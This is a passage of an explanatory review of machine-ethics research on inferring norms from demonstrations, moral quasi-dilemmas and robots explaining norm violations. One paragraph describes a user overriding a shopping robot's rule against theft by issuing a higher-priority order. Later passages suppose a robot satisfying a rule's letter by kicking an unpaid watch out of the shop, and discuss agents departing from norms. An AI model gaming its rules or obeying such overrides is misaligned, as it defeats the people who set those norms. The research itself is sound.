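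That explanation is mistaken. The state includes the robot's last action, which a robot that has obeyed the norm so far can use as a memory. It should start giving care when the patient consents, stop when the patient withdraws consent, and otherwise repeat its last action. This stationary policy follows the norm perfectly, and a Markov reward function that rewards each of these choices makes it optimal.

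The algorithm could not find such a reward because it assigned one value to each of the six states and none to actions. In this MDP the next state depends only on the robot's action and on chance, so if rewards depend only on the state, the same action is best in every state. The algorithm could only learn to always give care, to never give it, or to be indifferent, and each of these is wrong about half the time. The paper's own definition of a reward function lets rewards depend on actions, so the experiment shows the limits of one set of features. The 2017 toy MDP is better evidence against Markov rewards.

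### The normative wager

Kasenberg and colleagues call their main argument a "normative wager". An apprentice may not know whether a demonstrator is maximising a reward or following norms. If it bets on IRL and the demonstrator follows norms, it may be unable to represent them. If it bets on norm inference and the demonstrator is maximising a reward, it can still learn something useful about the behaviour. Norm inference is therefore the safer bet. The evidence for each combination is uneven:

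| | Demonstrator maximises a reward | Demonstrator follows a norm |
|---|---|---|
| **IRL** | Assumed to work | Failed on the consent task, with rewards for states only |
| **Norm inference** | Often came close in a small grid | Worked in part on SlimChance and CleaningWorld; not run on the consent task |

Kasenberg and colleagues report that IRL fails on the task with the consent norm but have no result for their own method on it, which is an important gap in the comparison. They write that norm inference could find this norm "in principle" but would take a long time. The norm has 15 symbols, and the longest formula in the 2017 results has five.

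Kasenberg and his co-authors tested norm inference on demonstrators that maximise a reward. In a 4-by-4 grid, each of the 16 cells had a random reward, and a move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8. The demonstrator, an optimal agent, produced 30 trajectories of 30 steps each. Norm inference, with one proposition for each cell, produced a list of norms, and an apprentice agent then used the norm planner to act on each of them. Over 50 trials, the apprentice's average reward was often close to the demonstrator's. The paper reports this result only as a scatter plot, without giving the average shortfall or comparing the apprentice with an inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) agent.

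The grid is also a favourable case because, when rewards belong to cells, the best behaviour is often to go to a good cell and stay near it, which "always be in this cell" describes well. The behaviour of a demonstrator who balanced many small rewards would be harder to describe in a short formula.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what an object will do. An observer who takes the physical stance towards a vacuum robot treats it as a set of atoms and molecules. One who takes the design stance assumes it does what its makers built it to do, and so expects it to return to its dock when the battery is low. One who takes the intentional stance treats it as an agent that wants a clean floor and believes the kitchen is dirty. Dennett argued that the intentional stance can help predict an object's behaviour even if the object has no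 beliefs or desires.

Kasenberg and colleagues think this justifies looking for norms in behaviour that no norm produced, as in the grid. Attributing a norm to a demonstrator means attributing an objective that people can reason and talk about, and some memory of the past. They argue that an agent maximising a Markov reward lacks both. But IRL also takes the intentional stance, since it explains behaviour by what the demonstrator wants.

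The intentional stance also provides weak support for accountability, which was the reason for preferring norms. It justifies attributing a norm whenever the norm predicts behaviour well. In CleaningWorld, G roomClean and the original norm predict the same actions but imply different reasons for them. A robot that explained its conduct by citing an inferred norm might therefore cite a rule that nobody holds.

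### Two objections

Kasenberg and colleagues agree that adding the patient's current preference to the state would work in the consent experiment, but they argue that neither the agent nor its designers will know in advance what a new norm requires the agent to remember. Knowing that, they say, is "virtually equivalent to knowing the norm". Storing the whole history is intractable, as they had argued in 2017. The remaining option is to adjust the state as the agent learns each norm, which norm inference does with the automaton.

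They then concede that other methods could learn the missing memory and the reward together, such as a recurrent neural network, which carries information from step to step in its hidden states. They object that people can't easily interpret such a network, which may make it unsuitable for ethics. The concession leaves interpretability as the main advantage of norm inference over these methods. Their claim about designers is also too strong, because a designer can make a robot remember the patient's last signal without knowing whether that signal should start care or stop it.

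The other objection is that norm inference needs someone to supply propositions such as consentGiven. Kasenberg and colleagues accept this, but answer that IRL usually needs hand-picked features too. They suggest that deep learning might extract propositions from raw sensor data, especially in combination with spoken instruction, though again with some loss of interpretability. This answer is hard to reconcile with their reply to the first objection. Deciding whether a nod or a silence counts as consent is a large part of the moral problem, and designers who have decided it already know which events matter and need to do little more to have the robot remember the latest one.

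### Faster searches and better questions

Later researchers have made the search for formulas much faster. In *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025), Roy, Pote and colleagues took 2 to 24 seconds to learn formulas about agents crossing a slippery 8-by-8 grid. Their method needs examples of both good and bad policies, each as a complete probabilistic model, whereas the 2017 method needed only a few recordings of good behaviour. It also tends to learn only what separates the two groups. When the good agents reached a campsite while avoiding holes and the bad agents only tried to reach the campsite, it returned "probably always avoid holes" and left out the campsite. The 2017 method has a similar bias, because anything a random agent does equally well doesn't count towards its score.

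Choosing among formulas that fit is still difficult. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) keeps a probability for each candidate formula, which shows how uncertain the choice is. Noisy recordings make the choice harder. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) allows for a limited number of errors in each recording. In one test, the true rule was that if a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next step. In three of four versions of the test, the method instead learned that if the air conditioning is on, the room must be occupied, which forbids cooling empty rooms but doesn't require cooling hot, occupied ones.

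Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2026), in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, learn an automaton directly from demonstrations instead of learning formulas. This is a form of grammatical inference, which the Tufts group had suggested in 2017. Designers supply the safety rules, and the algorithm enforces them throughout learning, so the automaton never permits unsafe behaviour even if the demonstrations are incomplete. This division of labour is attractive for moral norms, although people must still write the most important rules.

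Kasenberg and Scheutz had proposed that an apprentice could also invent new situations and request demonstrations in them. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, give the teacher an easier task, which is to say whether a sequence of events is acceptable. Their learner lists every formula up to a certain size that fits the answers so far, picks two, and finds a sequence that one accepts and the other rejects. The teacher's answer eliminates at least one of them. When the learner compared all the remaining candidates, it identified all 36 target formulas. It needed about six questions on average after ten initial examples, or between two and three when it could ask only about sequences possible in a given environment.

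Questions of this kind could settle the ambiguity in CleaningWorld. The learner could describe a robot that sits in its dock while someone else cleans the room, and ask whether that is acceptable. Such questions also suit moral norms, because a teacher can reject a described stabbing without anyone demonstrating one. But the learner must be able to ask about things that don't happen in its own environment. In a taxi simulation, Roy and Huang's learner could not distinguish "deliver the passenger" from "pick up the passenger, then deliver", because the taxi cannot deliver a passenger it has not picked up.

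The teacher in these tests was a program that never made a mistake, and no target formula had more than seven symbols. The consent norm has 14 symbols, as Roy and Huang count them. One search with a limit of nine symbols generated 31 million formulas, about eight times as many as searches with a limit of eight. If growth continued at that rate, a search with a limit of 14 would generate about a trillion formulas. Teachers can narrow the search with hints in ordinary language, but when the learner used wrong hints to exclude formulas, it found the target in only 54 to 74 per cent of runs.

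### Learning norms from self-interested agents

The normative wager treats demonstrators as either maximising a reward or following norms, whereas people usually do both. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, build this into the learner. It assumes that everyone pursues their own reward within a shared set of norms, and so treats behaviour that goes against someone's interests as evidence of a norm. After seeing an action a, it updates its belief in each possible norm ν by Bayes' rule:

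P(ν | a) ∝ P(a | ν) P(ν)

To calculate P(a | ν), it plans what a self-interested agent would do if ν were in force.

In a simulated community that grows apples beside a river, the learner watched three experienced agents and considered 68 possible norms. Within 300 steps it had high confidence in most of the five real ones. By the end it had accepted 83 per cent of the real norms on average, but only 32 per cent of the norms it accepted were real. For example, it accepted a norm against moving about when the river was more than 55 per cent polluted, because the other agents cleaned the river so regularly that it never got that dirty.

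The learner also struggled with a norm that farmers must pay the agents who clean the river. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed, so it tended to conclude that the norm didn't exist. This is the SlimChance problem again, even though this method accounts for how agents plan. Oldenburg and Tan say better learners should distinguish an unintentional failure to comply from the absence of a norm.

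Large language models can state their guesses about norms in ordinary language instead of formulas. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as newcomers to simulated places such as a café or a clothes shop. Each place had one hidden and deliberately arbitrary norm, such as which door to leave by or what shape a queue should take, and anyone who broke it received a visible mark. After 200 steps, the newcomer had to complete new tasks without breaking the norm. The best model succeeded in 55.3 per cent of test episodes. The models sometimes corrected themselves after receiving a mark, but they learned little from watching others obey or break the norm, and further training barely improved this.

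## Explaining decisions, moral quasi-dilemmas and later views, 2018 to 2026

The 2018 planner has a complete model of its environment, so it can establish that no course of action satisfies all its norms before it chooses which ones to violate. Outside a simulation, an agent can rarely be sure of that. In *Quasi-Dilemmas for Artificial Moral Agents*, Kasenberg, Sarathy and colleagues (2018) define a moral quasi-dilemma as a situation in which every course of action the agent knows of so far violates some moral requirement. Unlike a norm conflict, which is a fact about the environment, a quasi-dilemma depends on what the agent knows. It may be a real dilemma, but the agent can prove this only by ruling out every possible plan, which is seldom feasible.

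### Looking for a way out

One of their examples is a version of the trolley problem in which the train's driver must decide what to do. The brakes have failed, five workers are on the track ahead, and a switch would send the train towards one worker instead. The driver has about ten seconds to act, and the cab is full of buttons and levers that might help. In another example, a military drone finds a terrorist who will soon kill twelve people, but firing now would also hit four civilians. A system that considers only whether to fire will miss the option of drawing the terrorist away from the civilians.

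Kasenberg and colleagues think a machine should search for a better plan for as long as it can, and stop while it still has time to carry out the least bad plan it has found. If the difficulty is the number of plans to check, searching uses up only time. If the machine lacks information about the world, it may have to experiment, and an experiment can make things worse or destroy the only solution. They concede that it may then be best to treat the situation as a real dilemma, but the machine may still have a duty to try things that are very unlikely to hurt, such as shouting and waving at the workers.

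They argue that the agent should search because an agent that treats a solvable case as a dilemma is certain to violate a norm unnecessarily. The rule for when to stop works well for the train driver, who knows the deadline, but less well for the drone, which has to guess when the terrorist will attack. The paper also gives no algorithm for the search. Deciding which of countless plans could matter morally is a version of the frame problem, the hard problem in AI of working out what is relevant without checking everything.

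In the June 2019 essay *The Chidi Anagonye Problem in Machine Ethics*, Kasenberg compared the 2018 planner to Chidi, a character in the sitcom *The Good Place* who thinks about the ethics of each decision for so long that he does little good. Kasenberg wrote that the planner runs quickly with three or four norms but can take hours with seven or eight. A car that reasoned like this might hit a pedestrian before deciding to swerve. The comparison is a little unfair, since the planner computes its policy in advance and could react at once to any situation it had planned for, but the delay matters when the norms or the surroundings are new.

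The essay recommends heuristics that people use, such as solving an easier problem, considering only the options that come to mind, and stopping at the first acceptable one. These are in tension with the advice on quasi-dilemmas, because considering only the options that come to mind is how people mistake a quasi-dilemma for a dilemma. Kasenberg wrote that the technical work did not yet include any of these ideas.

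In January 2021, Kasenberg returned to the subject in *Moral Quasidilemmas and the Tuvix Problem*, an essay about an episode of *Star Trek: Voyager*. A transporter accident merges two crew members, Tuvok and Neelix, into a new person called Tuvix. Captain Janeway later has the two separated against Tuvix's will, which ends his life. Kasenberg leans slightly towards thinking the separation was wrong, but mainly objects that nobody looked for a way to save all three. The crew had no deadline, and a transporter had duplicated a man in another *Star Trek* series.

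In the essay, Kasenberg faults the crew for not searching, even if no solution existed. This is a stronger position than in the 2018 paper, which called for research into how people assign blame for searching or failing to search. But he asks only that the crew spend "some time" searching, and a machine without a deadline would need to know how much time is enough.

### How the robot answers "why?"

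An agent that violates a norm may have to explain why. *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that does this in English. *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020) gives the algorithm that works out what the explanation should contain.

Their test task is a new version of ShopWorld. A robot shops for a user who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but it has enough money for only one. One rule is not to leave the shop with anything it has not bought, and the other is to leave with as many things as possible. The rules are written in an extension of LTL that can refer to objects, and the robot counts one violation for each object involved in breaking a rule. Each rule has a priority, and violating a higher-priority rule once is worse than violating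 a lower-priority one any number of times. The rule against theft has the higher priority, so the robot buys the glasses and leaves.

Suppose the user asks why it didn't leave with everything. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Check that the premise is true. It is, since the robot left without the watch. If the user had asked why it bought nothing, the robot would have replied that it bought the glasses.
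2. Check that the premise could have been false. The robot could have left with both items by stealing one. If the question had been why it didn't *buy* everything, the answer would have been that this was impossible.
3. Add "leave with everything" as a temporary rule that outranks all the others, and plan again. This produces the best trajectory in which the premise is false: pick up both items, buy the watch, and leave.
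4. Compare the two trajectories. In the real one the robot stole nothing and left one item behind. In the alternative it steals one item and leaves nothing behind, which is worse.

The robot replies that it could have left with everything, "but that would have broken more important rules". If the user asks how that would have been worse, it answers that leaving with glasses it has not bought is worse than leaving without the watch. Sometimes the alternative is equally good. When the user asks why it bought the glasses, the robot replies that it could have avoided buying them without breaking more important rules, and if questioned further, it describes buying the watch instead.

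To produce these sentences, the software has to turn formulas into English. In logic, the rule against theft is

⟨o⟩. G ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))

where ⟨o⟩ means that each object counts separately. The software reads this as "for every object o" and moves the negation to the front: there is no o such that, at some point, the robot leaves, is holding o and has not bought o. Leaving is the only action, so it becomes the main verb. Holding goes into a "while" clause and not having bought goes into a "which" clause. The software then replaces o with "anything", drops "at some point" and adds "must". The result is "I must not leave the store while holding anything which I have not bought".

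The English translation is not always exact. The other rule requires the robot to leave with as many things as possible, but the robot says that it must leave with everything. Kasenberg and colleagues accepted this to keep the sentences simple.

### What the explanations cannot cover

The translator handles only "always" or "eventually" applied to a list of simple facts. It can't express the two norms in the 2017 toy MDP or the consent norm of 2018, because those norms nest one temporal operator inside another. The Tufts group had originally used these norms as its examples when arguing for temporal logic.

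The explanation algorithm accepts more formulas but works only in a world without chance, which excludes both the vacuum robot and the caregiving robot. When chance is involved, one alternative plan could lead to many trajectories. Kasenberg and colleagues say it is unclear how best to explain a bad outcome caused by bad luck.

The 2020 planner also treats each norm as either satisfied or violated, whereas the 2018 planner adds up a discounted penalty for each time step. This change stops the choice of discount factor from affecting the robot's priorities, but it brings back a problem that the 2018 planner solved. Once the robot has broken an "always" norm, that norm gives it no reason to limit further violations. The conference poster for the paper calls the 2020 planner "impractical for nontrivial domains".

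### What readers thought of the answers

Kasenberg and colleagues tested the 2019 system on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with usable data from 89 people. Each participant read five dialogues in one of three versions. The first contained the system's real answers. The second had vague, handwritten answers that mentioned no specific rules, such as "The alternative was impossible." The third gave the same content as the first, but in logic barely translated into English, such as "For every thing, eventually leave the store and holding thing". After each dialogue, participants rated three statements on a five-point scale.

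| Statement | Real answers compared with vague ones | Real answers compared with near-literal logic |
|---|---|---|
| I understand what the robot is trying to communicate | Higher (p < .001) | Higher (p < .001) |
| I understand how the robot makes decisions | Higher (p = .001) | Higher (p < .001) |
| I trust this robot's ability to obey norms in a principled way | No significant difference (p = .060) | Higher (p = .004) |

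The version people read accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the first two ratings and 12 per cent of the variation in trust. The paper concludes that the study confirmed its hypotheses, but it did not confirm the hypothesis that trust would be higher than in both other versions. The 2020 paper corrects this and warns that the study does not support the explanation algorithm itself.

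The near-literal logic did no better than the vague answers on any of the three ratings. The group's case for LTL rests on people being able to read it, but these readers needed a good translation. Experts can also make mistakes with LTL. In its main example, the 2020 paper writes the question about leaving with everything as a formula that means "why did you leave with nothing?", which has a false premise because the robot left with the glasses.

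The study measured only whether people felt they understood the robot. It did not test whether they could predict what the robot would do next or recognize a robot with a bad rule. A fluent explanation could increase trust in a robot whether its rules were good or bad.

### Changing the rules in conversation

*Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot whose norms users can change as well as ask about. "You must not leave the store" adds a norm, and "You may leave the store" removes it. Users can also pose hypotheticals with "suppose". If a user tells the robot to suppose that it didn't have to leave with everything, it replies that it would simply have left the store and broken no rules. If the user then says "make it so", the robot adopts the change.

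This partly provides the correction through conversation that Arnold and colleagues asked for in 2017. But the robot also judges its past behaviour by the new norms. After a user forbids it to leave the shop, it reports that it broke that rule by leaving earlier, but a fair account would add that the rule didn't exist at the time.

A more serious problem is that each new norm takes priority over the older ones. A user could order the robot to leave with both items, and the order would outrank the rule against theft. To guard against malicious users, Kasenberg and colleagues suggest letting only trusted users remove norms, or making some moral norms impossible to remove. Neither measure would be enough on its own, because a user can override the rule against theft without removing it. The system would also have to limit which norms a user can add, or how highly they rank.

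### Whether the explanations provide accountability

The robot's answers come from the same norms, priorities and model of the world that it used to choose its actions. Scheutz and Little argue that agents with explicit norms are therefore explainable "in a strong sense", and that agents without them cannot give genuine explanations because they cannot represent a norm conflict. The first claim is fair within limits, since a user who disagrees with the robot's priorities can find out what they are and object.

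Mistakes in planning are harder to find. The system assumes that the robot acted optimally, so it never checks whether the alternative would have been better. The robot can admit that it broke a rule, but not that it should have done something else. If it had misread a price, it would report that buying both items was impossible, without giving a reason.

A later paper by Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, *Explaining In Time*, sets a more demanding standard. It argues that a social robot's explanations must accurately represent how it came to act, what purposes its actions served and which norms it recognised. The shopping robot's explanations come closest to this standard on norms. They cover purposes only where designers have written them as rules, and they include almost nothing about how the robot came to act.

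An explanation could meet this standard even if the norms were wrong or the robot did not understand them as people do. A robot forbidden to leave the shop while holding anything unpaid for could kick the watch out of the door, walk out after it, and truthfully explain that it had broken no rule against theft. The same rule would forbid it to carry an unpaid first-aid kit to someone bleeding on the pavement.

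In *Understanding the spirit of a norm* (2023), Arnold and Scheutz address this difficulty. They argue that rigid interpretation often misses the spirit of a norm, and that earlier proposals in machine ethics, whether based on logic or data, had not considered how to capture it. That criticism applies to their own lab's planners as well as to reinforcement learning. They propose combining learning from data with common-sense inference. A robot that inferred that the rule exists to protect the shopkeeper from loss would have a reason not to kick the watch out of the door.

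Such a robot would also have reasons to break rules. *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* (2023) describes this as a basic tension in designing responsible agents, which must respect norms but depart from them when blind obedience would lead to worse outcomes. This complicates accountability by making the robot's explanations harder to check. The shopping robot can cite a rule it was given, but a robot that acts on the spirit of a rule must also defend its inference about the rule's purpose.
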